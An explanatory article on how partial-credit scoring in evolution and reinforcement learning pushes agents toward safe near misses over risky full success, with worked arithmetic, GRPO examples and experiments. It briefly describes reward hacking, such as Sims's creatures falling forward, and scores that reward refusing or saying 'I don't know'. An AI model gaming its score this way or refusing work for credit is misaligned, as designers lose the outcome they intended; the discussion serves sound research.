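# How partial-credit scoring shapes risk-taking in evolved and reinforcement-learning agents

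## What is partial credit, and why are agents scored with it?

Partial credit is the score an agent earns for an outcome short of full success. An agent here is any program that acts and gets a score for the result, such as a robot controller, a game player or a language model writing code. Designers improve agents by artificial evolution, which breeds new agents from the best scorers, or by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a single agent toward the behaviour that scored well. If only full success earns a score, an untrained agent can be left with nothing to learn from, so designers often give some credit for coming close. But if coming close is easy and earns enough credit, an agent may score more by doing that every time than by attempting what its designer wanted.

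Suppose an agent in a simple video game is meant to get onto a platform. If it jumps, it has a three in ten chance of landing on the platform, which scores 1 point, and otherwise it falls into a pit and scores nothing. If it walks to the foot of the platform, it can never climb up, but it gets 0.4 points of partial credit for being near, which the designer added to encourage progress. Over ten tries, an agent that always jumps scores about 3 points and reaches the platform about three times, while one that always walks scores 4 points and never reaches it.

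The score is the number that training or selection acts on. Evolution researchers call it fitness, and reinforcement-learning researchers call it reward. The intended objective is what the designer wants achieved, whether or not the score measures it. In the game, the objective is an agent on the platform. An all-or-nothing score gives 1 for full success and 0 for everything else, so its average is the success rate. Under such a score, the jumper would average 0.3 and the walker 0. The 0.4 points of partial credit put the walker ahead, as would any credit above 0.3, the break-even credit for this jump.

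Walking is the safe strategy in this game, meaning that its score varies little and it rarely or never achieves full success. Jumping is the risky strategy because it achieves full success more often but scores badly when it fails. "Safe" refers only to the low variance of the score, so a delivery robot that flattens the same flower bed on every run, for the same middling score, is also playing safe. Similarly, a "near miss" is a failed outcome that scores close to success, which may not be the one a spectator would choose. A jump that falls a centimetre short ends in the pit and earns 0, while standing at the foot of the platform earns 0.4.

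### How evolution uses a score

An evolutionary algorithm starts with a population, for example a hundred neural networks with random connection strengths. Each network controls the agent in its environment for a while, and the computer turns the resulting behaviour into a fitness value. The algorithm then selects the networks with higher fitness as parents. Their offspring are copies with small random changes, called mutations, and some algorithms also mix the code of two parents. The offspring form the next generation, and the cycle repeats, usually until a network is good enough or the allotted computation runs out. *Evolutionary robotics* (Doncieux et al., 2015) describes this loop for robots, where the controller, the body or both may evolve.

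The details of selection vary. In *Evolution of Complex Autonomous Robot Behaviors using Competitive Fitness*, Nelson, Grant and colleagues (2003) evolved robots to play capture the flag. The fitter half of the population reproduced by mutation alone, and their offspring replaced the other half.

The loop compares one number per network and never uses the intended objective. If each network plays the platform game enough times for luck to average out, the walkers have a fitness of 0.4 and the jumpers 0.3, so the walkers leave more offspring. In their survey *Fitness functions in evolutionary robotics*, Nelson, Barlow and Doitsidis (2008) argue that the fitness function often limits the quality of an evolved controller. The usual symptom is a plateau late in a run, when the function can no longer distinguish between individuals in the population.

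### How reinforcement learning uses a score

Reinforcement learning usually trains one agent. The agent picks its actions using a policy, which is normally a neural network. The policy assigns probabilities to actions, so the same agent will sometimes jump and sometimes walk. The rewards from one attempt add up to its return. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return, which is the average over chance in both the game and the policy's choices. When a language model answers a question, there is often only one reward, given at the end, and in that case the return equals the score.

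Policy-gradient methods raise the expected return through many small changes to the network's weights. The agent makes some attempts. The method gives each attempt an advantage, which measures how much better it did than a baseline, and then changes the weights so that attempts with a positive advantage become more probable and attempts with a negative one less so. In symbols, the weights move in the direction of the average, over attempts, of

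A × ∇ log π(y)

where y is the attempt, A its advantage, π(y) the probability that the policy gave it, and ∇ log π(y) the direction in weight space that raises this probability fastest. *C-GRPO* (2026) trains language models with this rule plus a penalty that limits how far the model drifts.

The baseline has to come from somewhere. An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains a second network, often about as large as the first, to predict how well an attempt should go. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) dropped that network. Its method, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO, lets the model make several attempts at the same question and uses their average reward as the baseline. The group-normalised advantage of an attempt is

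A = (r − m) / s

where r is the attempt's reward, m the average reward in its group and s the group's standard deviation. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, used the same formula, with 16 attempts per question, to train a model to reason.

Suppose the agent in the platform game makes four attempts, two jumps and two walks, and one of the jumps lands. The average reward is 0.45 and the standard deviation is 0.357.

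| Attempt | Reward | Reward minus average | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump, lands | 1 | +0.55 | +1.54 |
| Jump, misses | 0 | −0.45 | −1.26 |
| Walk | 0.4 | −0.05 | −0.14 |
| Walk | 0.4 | −0.05 | −0.14 |

The landed jump becomes more probable and the missed jump less probable. The walks also become slightly less probable, because the one success raised the average above 0.4. These figures use the standard deviation that divides by the number of attempts, as in *Dr. MAS* (2026). *Luck Is Not Skill* (2026) divides by one fewer, which would shrink every advantage by about 13% without changing the order. That paper also shows how heavily the advantage formula can penalize a single bad result. If seven of eight attempts score 1 and the eighth scores 0, the eighth gets −2.47 and each of the others gets +0.35.

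### Why designers pay for failure

Suppose a beginner lands one jump in a thousand. With an all-or-nothing score and groups of 16 attempts, about 98% of groups will contain only zeros. In those groups, the average and standard deviation are both 0, so the formula gives zero divided by zero. *TRCA* (2026) sets the advantage to 0 in such cases, so the rewards don't push the policy in any direction. *TRCA* adds that some failed attempts may have come much closer than others, but that their final outcomes alone cannot rank them.

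Reinforcement learning researchers call this situation sparse reward, and evolutionary roboticists call it the bootstrap problem. If a hundred networks all have a fitness of 0, selection has no basis for favoring any of them. *An overview on automatic design of robot controllers for complex tasks* (2015) describes the whole population as sitting on a flat plain in a landscape where height represents fitness. Gomes and colleagues (2013), in *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search*, note that such a population starts to drift. They distinguish this problem from deception, where the fitness function steers the population in the wrong direction.

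Suppose four beginner attempts consist of two missed jumps and two walks. An all-or-nothing score ties them, so each gets an advantage of 0. Adding 0.4 points for being near breaks the tie, giving each walk +1 and each missed jump −1. The agent can now learn from these attempts, but it learns to walk. The size of the credit doesn't matter within this group because dividing by the standard deviation cancels it. A credit of 0.01 would produce almost exactly the same +1 and −1.

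In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) gave the best-known demonstration that intermediate rewards can be indispensable. They evolved small self-copying computer programs that competed for processing time. A program that performed a logic function ran faster, from 2 times as fast for the easiest functions to 32 times for the hardest. The hardest function compares two 32-bit strings and marks the positions where they agree. It evolved in 23 of 50 populations when all nine functions were rewarded, but in none of 50 when it was the only one rewarded, even though those populations tried more variants on average (21.5 million against 12.2 million).

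The successful populations moved past the simpler rewarded functions to the hardest one, apparently in large part because rewards rose steeply with difficulty. In 20 of the 23 cases, the mutation that first produced the hardest function would have lowered fitness if that function had earned no reward, because the mutation did damage elsewhere, usually to simpler functions that were already being rewarded.

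In the training of language models, it is common for every attempt in a group to get the same score. *Selective Rollout* (2026) found that such groups made up 42% of the total on average in ALFWorld, a text game of household chores, and that all-failure groups were more frequent early in training. *EP-GRPO* (2026) found same-score groups in 59% of training steps on a set of mathematics problems, with eight attempts at each problem. The second figure overstates the case for partial credit because it includes groups in which every attempt succeeded. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) looked only at problems on which every attempt failed and found that the model performed worse when their share was larger (a correlation of −0.86), but a weak model will fail more problems whatever the cause of its weakness. In *What Broke & Why*, a handbook built around failed training runs, Verma (2026) tells readers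 to use partial credit when the reward is stuck at zero.

Partial credit helps only if it differs between attempts that the agent actually makes, as Li and Shi (2026) explain in *RLVP*. Four attempts at repairing a program that all fail the hidden test can still differ in how far they got, but if none makes any progress, they all get zero credit for progress too. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, found this problem with a small language model that had to find paths through a star-shaped graph with ten long branches. Two of the methods they tried give credit for intermediate steps, judging each step by whether attempts continued from it succeed. No attempt ever succeeded, so no step earned credit. When a more capable model continued the attempts, credit was non-zero about half the time, but the small model still did not learn the task.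 Adding easier graphs, with five branches of five nodes, worked with an ordinary all-or-nothing score.

Partial credit commonly takes one of these forms:

- Distance to a target: a robot scores more the closer it stops to the exit of a maze.
- Fraction of tests passed: a program that passes seven of its ten tests scores 0.7.
- Staged milestones: each intermediate achievement earns its own payment, as the simpler logic functions did for Lenski and colleagues.
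- Points for abstaining: a language model that replies "I don't know" scores more than one that answers wrongly.

Designers also combine partial credit with a score for success. In the capture-the-flag experiment, Nelson and colleagues penalised robots for travelling less than half the length of the arena, but only until a controller won a game. After that, only its wins counted towards its fitness. Controllers needed this early help. In a run held entirely in the hardest maze, no controller won both of its games in a tournament before the hundredth generation.

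In specification gaming, often called reward hacking, an agent scores well in a way that its designer did not foresee. Lehman (2019), in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, recalls simulated creatures that Karl Sims rewarded for moving forward, and which evolved into tall, rigid bodies that fell over in the right direction. Designers usually respond by finding the loophole and changing the score to close it. The agent at the foot of the platform, however, is collecting the 0.4 points that its designer chose to award for standing there, so there is no loophole to close.

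## When does partial credit make the safe option score higher?

The safe option scores higher when the partial credit for its failures is worth more than the full successes lost by choosing it. The credit needed depends on how often each option succeeds and what each earns when it fails.

### The break-even credit

Let the risky option succeed fully with probability p and score 0 otherwise, so that its expected score is p. The safe option succeeds with a lower probability q. The rest of the time, which is a share 1 − q of its attempts, it earns the credit c. Its expected score is q + (1 − q)c, and it beats the risky option when

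q + (1 − q)c > p

Subtracting q from both sides and dividing by 1 − q gives

c > (p − q) / (1 − q)

The right-hand side is the break-even credit. Its numerator is the success rate an agent gives up by playing safe, and its denominator is how often the safe option earns the credit. In the platform game, the walker never reaches the platform, so q is 0 and the break-even credit is p, which is 0.3.

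If the risky option succeeds with probability p = 0.5 and the safe one with probability q = 0.1, the break-even credit is 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44. If the designer awards 0.5, the safe option averages 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55, against 0.5 for the risky one. Over a hundred attempts, an agent that switches to the safe option gains about 5 points but loses about 40 of the successes the designer wanted.

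The next table keeps the risky option's success rate at 0.5 and varies the safe option's.

| Safe option's success rate | Break-even credit | Successes lost per 100 attempts by playing safe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 0.44 | 40 |
| 0.25 | 0.33 | 25 |
| 0.4 | 0.17 | 10 |

A safe option that sometimes succeeds needs less credit to come out ahead, but the agent that chooses it also gives up less.

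The break-even credit also rises with the agent's skill. With a credit of 0.4, walking scores higher than jumping for an agent that lands three jumps in ten, but lower for one that lands eight in ten. The same credit can be too high at the start of training and harmless at the end, if the agent practices jumping enough to improve. Without that practice, it may keep walking even though skilled jumping would score higher, which is a failure of the search rather than the scoring.

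### When the risky option's failures earn credit too

So far, a failed risky attempt has earned nothing. If it earns the same credit c as a failed safe attempt, the expected scores are p + (1 − p)c and q + (1 − q)c. The first minus the second is

(p − q)(1 − c)

which is positive for any credit below 1. The risky option stays ahead however generous the credit is, as long as a near miss pays less than a success. With p = 0.5, q = 0.1 and c = 0.5, the scores are 0.75 and 0.55. Under an all-or-nothing score they were 0.5 and 0.1. The gap has halved, but the order is the same.

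Partial credit changes which option scores higher only if the two options' failures earn different amounts of credit. If every failure earns the same credit c, an option with success rate p scores c + (1 − c)p, so the option that succeeds more often still scores higher for any c below 1. Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty, treats two scales as equivalent when one equals the other multiplied by a positive constant, plus a constant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) compares such scales to Celsius and Fahrenheit, which put any two temperatures in the same order.

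In practice the two kinds of failure will often earn different amounts. If a failed risky attempt earns d on average, the safe option scores higher when

c > (p − q + (1 − p)d) / (1 − q)

For p = 0.5 and q = 0.1, the threshold is about 0.44 + 0.56d. If failed risky attempts earn 0.2, the safe option's failures have to earn more than 0.56 for it to score higher. If failed risky attempts lose a point (d = −1), the threshold drops to about −0.11, so the penalty alone makes the safe option score higher, even when its failures earn no credit.

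The platform game gives unequal credit because its designer measures nearness at the end of the attempt, when a jumper that missed is at the bottom of the pit. Suppose the designer measured the closest approach instead, and missed jumps earned 0.4 on average, as walks do. Jumping would then score 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.58, against 0.4 for walking. This change would remove the distortion without reducing the credit, so beginners would still earn something for their misses.

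The same arithmetic applies when a language model has to satisfy two constraints in one answer. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) compares a reward that gives 0.5 for each satisfied constraint with one that gives 1 only when the answer satisfies both. Suppose a model can either satisfy one constraint every time or try for both and succeed in 40% of attempts. If its failed attempts satisfy neither constraint, the one-constraint answer scores higher under the half-credit reward, with 0.5 against 0.4 on average. If its failed attempts still satisfy one, trying for both scores higher, with 0.7 on average against 0.5. In the paper's experiments with Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, both rewards tended to work well when the model started out satisfying the two constraints about equally often.

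### When credit grows with closeness

Many scoring rules give more partial credit the closer the agent gets to the goal. The shape of that increase can determine whether the safe or the risky option scores higher.

Suppose a target will appear at −1 or +1 on a line, with equal probability, and the agent must choose its position before it knows which. It can pick one of those points and end up either 0 or 2 units from the target, or stand in the middle and always be 1 unit away.

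| What the score measures | Committing to a side | Standing in the middle | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected squared error | 2 | 1 | Middle |
| Expected distance | 1 | 1 | Tie |
| Expected square root of distance | 0.71 | 1 | Commit |
| Chance of a catch | 0.5 | 0 | Commit |

The first three rows measure errors, so lower is better, while in the last row higher is better. Most designers would consider all four reasonable ways to reward reaching the target, but the agent's best action depends on which one is used.

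Suppose the target is equally likely to be at −1 or +1, and the error is the agent's distance from it raised to the power a. Committing to one side gives an average error of 2^a/2, while staying in the middle gives an error of 1. The middle is therefore better when a is above 1, and committing is better when a is below 1. When a is exactly 1, every position between the two sides ties, because moving toward one possible target takes the agent equally far from the other. With squared error, an agent at position x has an expected error of 1 + x², so every small step toward the centre improves its score. Evolution or reinforcement learning can therefore move the agent gradually to the centre, where it never catches anything.

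The reason is Jensen's inequality. The agent's average distance is 1 whether it commits or not, but committing spreads the distances out to 0 and 2. If the curve that turns distance into score bends downward (a concave curve), the score at the average distance is higher than the average of the scores at 0 and 2, so not committing scores higher on average. If the curve bends upward (a convex curve), committing scores higher on average, and if it is a straight line, the two options tie. The errors in the table become scores when given a minus sign. Minus the squared distance is concave, and minus the square root of the distance is convex.

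Statisticians know the same fact as a rule about forecasts. A forecaster giving a single number minimises expected squared error by choosing the mean of the possible outcomes, and minimises expected distance from the outcome by choosing the median. Under an all-or-nothing score, the best choice is roughly the most likely value. In the two-sided example, the mean is 0, any number from −1 to +1 is a median, and the two sides are the most likely values.

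An all-or-nothing score has to allow some margin of error. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) explains that the best forecast is then the midpoint of whichever interval of the permitted width is most likely to contain the outcome. For the agent on the line, a reach of 0.5 makes it best to pick a side. With a reach of 1 or more, it can catch the target every time from the middle, so the middle is the best position and a designer would have no reason to object to it.

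Gneiting also shows that a mismatched score can rank a well-informed forecaster below a less informed one. In a simulation of 100,000 forecasts of a volatile asset price, a statistician who knew how the prices arose always forecast their true mean, while a pessimist forecast 0.05 every day. The pessimist had a slightly lower average distance from the actual price (0.96 against 0.97), but the statistician had a much lower squared error (5.07 against 7.61). Most prices were low and a few were very high, so the median was less than half the mean. Average distance rewards forecasting the median, and a forecaster who knew to do so scored 0.86. The statistician lost to the pessimist on that measure only by forecasting the mean.

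Similarly, people reaching for a target aim differently when they see their error than when they learn only whether they hit. In *Dissociating error-based and reinforcement-based loss functions during sensorimotor learning*, Cashaback, McGregor and colleagues (2017) had volunteers reach for a target without seeing their arm, and secretly shifted the cursor sideways by a random amount. The shifts were skewed, so their mean differed from their most common value. Aiming 5.4 mm to one side minimised squared error, while aiming 10.7 mm to the same side hit the target most often. Thirty people who saw only where the cursor landed ended up aiming at 5.4 mm, and thirty who learned only whether they had hit ended up close to 10.7 mm. Another thirty got both kinds of feedback and two Canadian cents for each hit. They aimed like the people who saw only where the cursor landed, even though this made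 them miss repeatedly.

That last result resembles the behavior of an agent that pursues partial credit at the expense of the objective, but the comparison is limited because the volunteers earned money only for hits, not for near misses. They could also see from the cursor which way to correct, which they couldn't have learned from a single number. The experiment is better evidence that people learn to aim for the mean from graded errors than that people value a near miss.

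### Risk aversion, and scores that reward gambling

Economists call a person risk-averse if they prefer a sure amount of money to a gamble with the same average. Expected utility theory represents this with a concave utility function. If someone's utility is the square root of their money, a sure $50 has a utility of about 7.1, while a coin toss between $100 and nothing has an expected utility of 5. Similarly, a concave score gives an agent more expected credit for a sure amount of distance or progress than for a gamble with the same average.

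A partial-credit score can produce cautious behaviour even in an agent that is not risk-averse. Standard reinforcement learning maximises the expected return and ignores its spread, an objective that *Reinforcement learning with an expectile-based objective* (Patel, Gupte and colleagues, 2026) calls risk-neutral. In the paper's small example, one action has an average cost of 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and another has an average cost of 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.4. A risk-neutral agent takes the first. To get the steadier action, the paper replaces the average with an expectile, a kind of average that can give high costs extra weight. With two steps left, taking the steadier action both times becomes the better plan only when costs above the expectile count a little over three times as much as costs below it. If the score is the squared error, a risk-neutral agent will stand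 between the two targets without any such change to its objective.

Selection can add its own curvature, because a population's long-run growth over generations depends on the average logarithm of its growth factors, and the logarithm is concave. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) applies this to a population whose members either take on a task or refuse it, in an environment that sometimes rewards one and sometimes the other. If the wrong action leaves no copies, the population grows fastest by matching the odds. For example, if taking on the task pays off 80% of the time, 80% of members should do it. If members who wrongly take on the task keep a tenth of their copies, the best share rises to about 89%, and if they keep a fifth or more, everyone should take on the task.

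Partial credit for wrongly refusing a task instead favors refusal. If members who wrongly refuse keep half their copies and those who wrongly take on the task keep none, growth is fastest when every member refuses, provided the task pays off half the time or less. The credit is again unequal, but here it changes the best mixture of strategies as well as the best single strategy.

Convex scores instead favor the risky option. For example, a robot might collect up to ten rock samples per trip. A flat route always yields six. A steep route yields all ten on half the trips and none on the others, when the robot gets stuck and loses its load.

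| Score for a trip | Flat route | Steep route |
|---|---|---|
| Fraction of samples collected | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Square root of the fraction | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| Square of the fraction | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| 1 for at least five samples, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1 for at least seven samples, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

The flat route brings back more samples on average, so it scores higher when the score is the plain fraction. Squaring the fraction puts the steep route ahead because a full load then scores far higher than a good but incomplete one.

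A pass mark can favour either the safe option or the risky one, depending on where it is set. A pass mark of seven samples is more than the safe option reliably delivers, so the safe option scores nothing and the agent has to gamble. With a pass mark of five, the safe option passes every time and the agent has no reason to try for more. All-or-nothing scoring is equivalent to a pass mark of ten, the highest possible. Scoring the agent on the best of several trips also favours the steep route, since one full load makes up for the failed trips.

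Whether the robot should take the steep route depends on what the samples are for. If the geologist values each sample equally, the steep route is worse because it returns one fewer per trip, on average, than the flat route, but if the geologist needs all ten to complete a survey, the flat route is of no use.

### A score based on distance: catching two falling objects

Goldenberg, Garcowski and Beer used a straight-line score in *May We Have Your Attention* (2004), where they evolved small neural networks that moved an agent left and right to catch two falling objects, one after the other. The agent started each trial with 200 points and lost one point for every unit of distance between its centre and each object's centre when that object landed. The evolutionary algorithm ranked agents by their average score over a set of trials.

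The researchers counted catches separately, but selection did not use that count. The agent was 30 units wide and the objects were 26, so they touched when their centres were up to 28 units apart, and any contact was a catch. A glancing catch at 28 units lost the agent 28 points and a miss at 29 units lost it 29, so the score had no sudden jump between a catch and a miss.

If an agent loses one point for each unit by which it misses an object, staying in the middle scores the same on average as a gamble with even odds. Suppose the second object is equally likely to land 50 units to the agent's left or 50 units to its right, and the agent cannot tell which. If it commits to one side, it loses either 0 or 100 points, which averages 50. If it stays put, it always loses 50. The two choices tie on score, although committing to a side catches the object half the time and staying put never does.

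The odds in the actual task were uneven, which breaks the tie. In 39% of trials, the second object was out of sight when the agent caught the first, and in 78% of those, the agent could find it by continuing in the direction it was already moving. If the two-sided target is at +1 with a probability of 0.78 and at −1 otherwise, committing to +1 gives an expected distance of 0.44, compared with 1 for the middle. A linear score should therefore favour committing to the likelier side, while a score based on squared error would still favour a compromise at the mean, 0.56.

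One of the evolved agents behaved this way. It followed the nearer object, caught it, and kept going in the same direction. It caught both objects in 97% of the trials where it needed to keep going and in 46% of the trials where it needed to turn back. Four of the other agents with the same network size showed a weaker version of this pattern. Goldenberg and colleagues describe no agent that waited between two possible landing points.

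We can't credit the straight-line score with this, because the researchers evolved no agents under squared error or a count of catches for comparison. They tentatively suggest that a fixed rule is easy for a small network to evolve, and that the trials on which it fails are too rare to lower its average much. Much of the uncertainty was also avoidable. Their best agent caught both objects in 99% of trials, so it could usually keep track of an object it no longer saw, and then it had no need to gamble or hedge.

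### When the safe choice is the right one

The designer may, however, have intended to reward the safe option, since a near miss is sometimes useful. For example, a delivery drone that cannot reliably land on a customer's balcony might do well to leave the parcel at the front desk, and giving it partial credit for that would be appropriate.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a cook deciding whether to crack one more egg into an omelette. A fresh egg would make the omelette large, a rotten one would ruin it, and leaving the egg out guarantees a small omelette. According to the continuity axiom of expected utility theory, there is some probability of a fresh egg at which the cook finds the two choices equally good. If a ruined omelette counts as 0 and a large one as 1, that probability is the value of the small omelette.

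Let v be the chance of full success, with total failure as the alternative, that the designer of a score would consider as good as a guaranteed near miss. If the credit c for a near miss equals v, and the score also values the other outcomes correctly, then the safe option scores higher exactly when the designer would prefer it. An agent that chooses the safe option in those cases is doing what the designer wants, even if it looks timid.

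A mismatch between c and v causes harm only when they fall on opposite sides of the break-even credit. In the earlier example, where the options have success rates of 0.5 and 0.1, the break-even credit is 0.44. If the designer values a near miss at 0.1, a credit of 0.3 is three times too high, but the risky option still scores higher, as the designer wants. A credit of 0.6 would make the safe option score higher. Conversely, if the designer values a near miss at 0.6 but sets the credit at 0.1, the agent will take risks that the designer would have refused.

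Researchers have made the second mistake with self-driving cars. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, tested published reward functions by comparing three outcomes: a completed trip, a car that stays parked, and a trip that ends in a crash halfway. For each function they looked for the success probability p at which driving and staying parked score the same:

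G(parked) = p × G(completed) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

where G is the total reward for a trip. If a crash scores −10, parking 0 and a completed trip 90, then p is 0.1, and the reward favours driving as long as fewer than nine trips in ten end in a crash. With a crash set to 0 and a completed trip to 1, this p is the credit for staying parked, and also the break-even success rate for a driver who could earn that credit by not driving.

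Of the nine reward functions the researchers could test this way, seven scored the halfway crash above staying parked. The other two scored the crash lowest, but their p was still far too low. Even the strictest of the nine would have scored driving above staying parked for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as the researchers' rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States. One of the nine came from a racing video game, where real-world safety standards do not apply. For the other eight, more credit for the safe option would have brought the score closer to what people want.

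Knox and colleagues also consider the counterargument that too large a crash penalty may prevent a car from learning to drive. While the car still drives badly, staying parked can have the higher expected score, so it may never set off. This is the break-even condition with a small p, and it can arise even when the penalty accurately reflects how much a crash matters.

The middle can also be the best choice even under an all-or-nothing score. Wong and Haith (2017), in *Motor planning flexibly optimizes performance under uncertainty about task goals*, asked people to start reaching toward two possible targets before they knew which was the real one. A reach succeeded only if it hit the right target at the required speed. In slow reaches, people who set off between the targets succeeded 74.5% of the time, against 48.3% for those who went straight for one of them, because there was time to change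 course. In fast reaches, which left less time, setting off between the targets succeeded 34.9% of the time, against 44.7% for going straight for one. People set off between the targets in about 76% of the slow reaches and 16% of the fast ones.

Participants chose their own direction on each trial, so the success rates do not come from a randomised comparison. However, the same reversal appeared in a second experiment with less time to prepare. Slow reaches hit the target more often than committing did, so they were not the safe option by the definitions used here, although someone who saw only the start of one could easily mistake it for hedging.

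## Why do agents settle for the safe option when the risky one scores higher?

An agent may play safe even when the risky option scores higher, because training or evolution never reaches that option. This search failure can produce the same behaviour as a badly set score, and partial credit can contribute to both problems.

Jueng (2026), in *Q-Learning Lab*, changed one reward in a small gridworld and found that the agent took a nearby reward both when it scored higher than a distant one and when it scored lower. The agent starts in one corner of a five-by-five grid. The goal in the opposite corner is eight steps away and gives 10 points, while a pit four steps away ends the attempt. Each step that reaches neither loses 0.1 points, and rewards lose 5% of their value for each step of delay. The pit normally subtracts 10 points, but Jueng made it add points instead. When the pit was worth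 20 points, going there scored higher than going to the goal, and the agent did so in all ten training runs. When the pit was worth 5, the agent still went there in all ten runs, although the goal was worth about 6.4 points from the starting corner and the pit about 4.0.

The pit would have needed a reward of 7.77 to score as well as the goal. With a reward of 5, the goal still scored higher, but the pit's reward kept the agent from learning to go to the goal. The pit was closer and ended each attempt, so the agent rarely got far enough to learn the goal's value. When the pit carried its usual penalty, an agent trained with the same method found the goal. Jueng at first mistook the result with the 5-point reward for reward hacking.

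### Skill that grows only with practice

Suppose standing at the foot of the platform earns 0.3 points, and the agent lands one jump in ten at first but would land nine in ten with practice. A practised jumper would average 0.9, three times what a walker gets. Let x be the probability that the policy picks a jump, and p the current success rate of jumps. The expected score is

xp + 0.3(1 − x)

A policy with two actions can set x through a single number θ, the log-odds of jumping. As θ rises, the expected score changes at the rate

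x(1 − x)(p − 0.3)

Both x and 1 − x are positive, so this gradient has the same sign as p − 0.3. With p at 0.1, training makes jumping rarer. The formula includes the jump's current success rate but doesn't account for how much that rate could improve.

The agent escapes only if its jumps improve quickly enough. Suppose it starts out jumping half the time, and every ten jumps raise its success rate by one percentage point, so that it needs 200 jumps to break even. If θ follows the average update after every attempt with a learning rate of 0.1, the probability of jumping falls to 22% before it recovers, and the agent completes its 200 jumps within about 700 attempts. With a learning rate of 0.5, the probability falls to about 1 in 8,000, and the same 200 jumps take about 450,000 attempts, far more than many training runs would include.

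If the 0.3 points are partial credit, they cause this failure. Without them, walking earns nothing and the gradient favours jumping from the start. With any credit between 0.1 and 0.9, training discourages jumping at first even though practised jumping would score higher. Above 0.9, walking scores higher anyway. But the same failure can happen without partial credit. If walkers could reach the platform three times in ten by a slow route, an all-or-nothing score would also give them an average of 0.3. A language model that earns points for saying "I don't know" is in a similar position while it is still learning to answer.

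When each option's average payoff is fixed, gradient methods do better in the long run. *Small steps no more* (2025) proves that a standard policy-gradient method eventually settles on the best option at any constant learning rate, as long as no two options have the same average payoff. Some more aggressive variants lack this guarantee because they can settle on one option so quickly that they never sample another.

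Even when training is guaranteed to converge to the best policy, it can take a long time. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) gives an example with three actions. A policy that started with probabilities of 5% for the best action, 1% for the second and 94% for the third was close to optimal after 100 updates. When the best action started at 1% and the second at 5%, the policy first moved toward a suboptimal action, and the best action's probability fell.

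Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, trace such delays to actions that score below average. When training makes one of these actions less likely, most of the freed probability goes to the action that is already most likely. They propose weighting each update by both the action's advantage and its improbability, so that a rare success counts for more. They prove that, for choices with fixed average payoffs, the escape time with this weighting grows only logarithmically with the initial imbalance between the probabilities.

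An agent can also lose an option that is already better because it rarely tries it. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) showed this in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* with small language models that learned to play text puzzles. In 95% of locked chests, the key works 80% of the time on each try. In the other 5% it never works, and the agent needs another tool, such as a hammer. After two failures with the key, a third try works about 34% of the time and the hammer about 57%. The reward was 1 for leaving the room in time and 0 otherwise, so partial credit played no part.

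The researchers controlled how often the models had seen a player switch tools at that point. When the switch appeared in at most 1 in 232 such decisions, none of 90 reinforcement-learning runs learned it. Training instead cut the models' small probability of choosing the hammer by between a quarter and a half, because the key kept earning rewards.

The expected number of groups of attempts with at least one attempt that switches and wins predicted whether a run would learn the switch. A run with about 35 such groups had even odds of learning it, while a run with about 10 had a one in ten chance and a run with about 80 had a nine in ten chance. These numbers are specific to this puzzle and training recipe, and the largest model had only 85 million parameters, but the pattern helps with some practical choices. With the total number of attempts held constant, 9 of 10 runs learned the switch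 in groups of 4 but only 1 of 10 in groups of 256, since a second winner in the same group adds little. Of 20 runs with four or eight times the usual budget, 15 learned a switch that no run had learned before. One long run succeeded for 9 of 10 seeds, but splitting the same budget into eight restarts succeeded for only 3 of 10.

### Random moves beside a cliff

An agent in training usually makes some random moves to keep learning where they lead. These moves make a strategy that leaves no room for error score badly, even if it would be the best one for an agent that never moved at random. Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning illustrates this with a task called cliff walking. The grid has 4 rows and 12 columns, as in the code that accompanies the example in *Numerical Computing with Python*. The agent starts in the bottom left corner and has to reach the bottom right, and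 the ten squares between them are a cliff. It loses 1 point for each move and 100 points for stepping off the cliff, which also sends it back to the start. It takes the move it estimates to be best 90% of the time and picks a random direction otherwise.

The textbook compares two learning methods, Q-learning and Sarsa. Both estimate the total reward that follows each move in each square. After every move, they adjust that estimate toward the reward just received plus the estimated value of what comes next. Q-learning calculates that value as if the agent will make the best available move next, while Sarsa uses the move the agent actually makes, which is sometimes random. Q-learning learns to walk directly along the edge, which is the shortest route, while Sarsa learns a longer route through the upper part of the grid. As long as both agents keep exploring, the Q-learning agent scores worse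 because it sometimes falls.

The edge route takes 13 moves and a route along the top row takes 17, so the edge saves 4 points. A random move goes in one of four directions, so the agent steps off 2.5% of the time on each of the ten squares beside the cliff. Ignoring other detours caused by random moves, about 22% of crossings end in a fall. The agent has to try again after each fall, so it falls about 0.29 times per completed trip and loses about 29 points. From the top row, the agent would have to move down three times to fall, and it can correct the first move.

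Sarsa's route is therefore the better one for an agent that sometimes moves at random. It is a search failure only if the designer turns off exploration after training and the agent keeps taking the long route. If the share of random moves shrinks gradually, both methods eventually settle on the route along the edge. By the rough count above, that route scores higher than the top row only when the share is below about 1.5%.

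Cliff walking has no partial credit, but in tasks that do, random moves can make the same amount of credit more harmful. Suppose a jump needs ten exact moves and lands 80% of the time if the agent makes all of them. If exploration spoils 5% of moves, and a single spoiled move ruins the jump, the success rate drops to about 48%. With a credit of 0.5 for walking to the foot of the platform, walking would then score higher than jumping during training, although jumping would score higher once the random moves stopped.

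### One bad result and no second try

An agent that avoids an option after poor results also stops collecting the evidence that could change its estimate of that option. *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) calls this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and never sat on one again, even a cold one.

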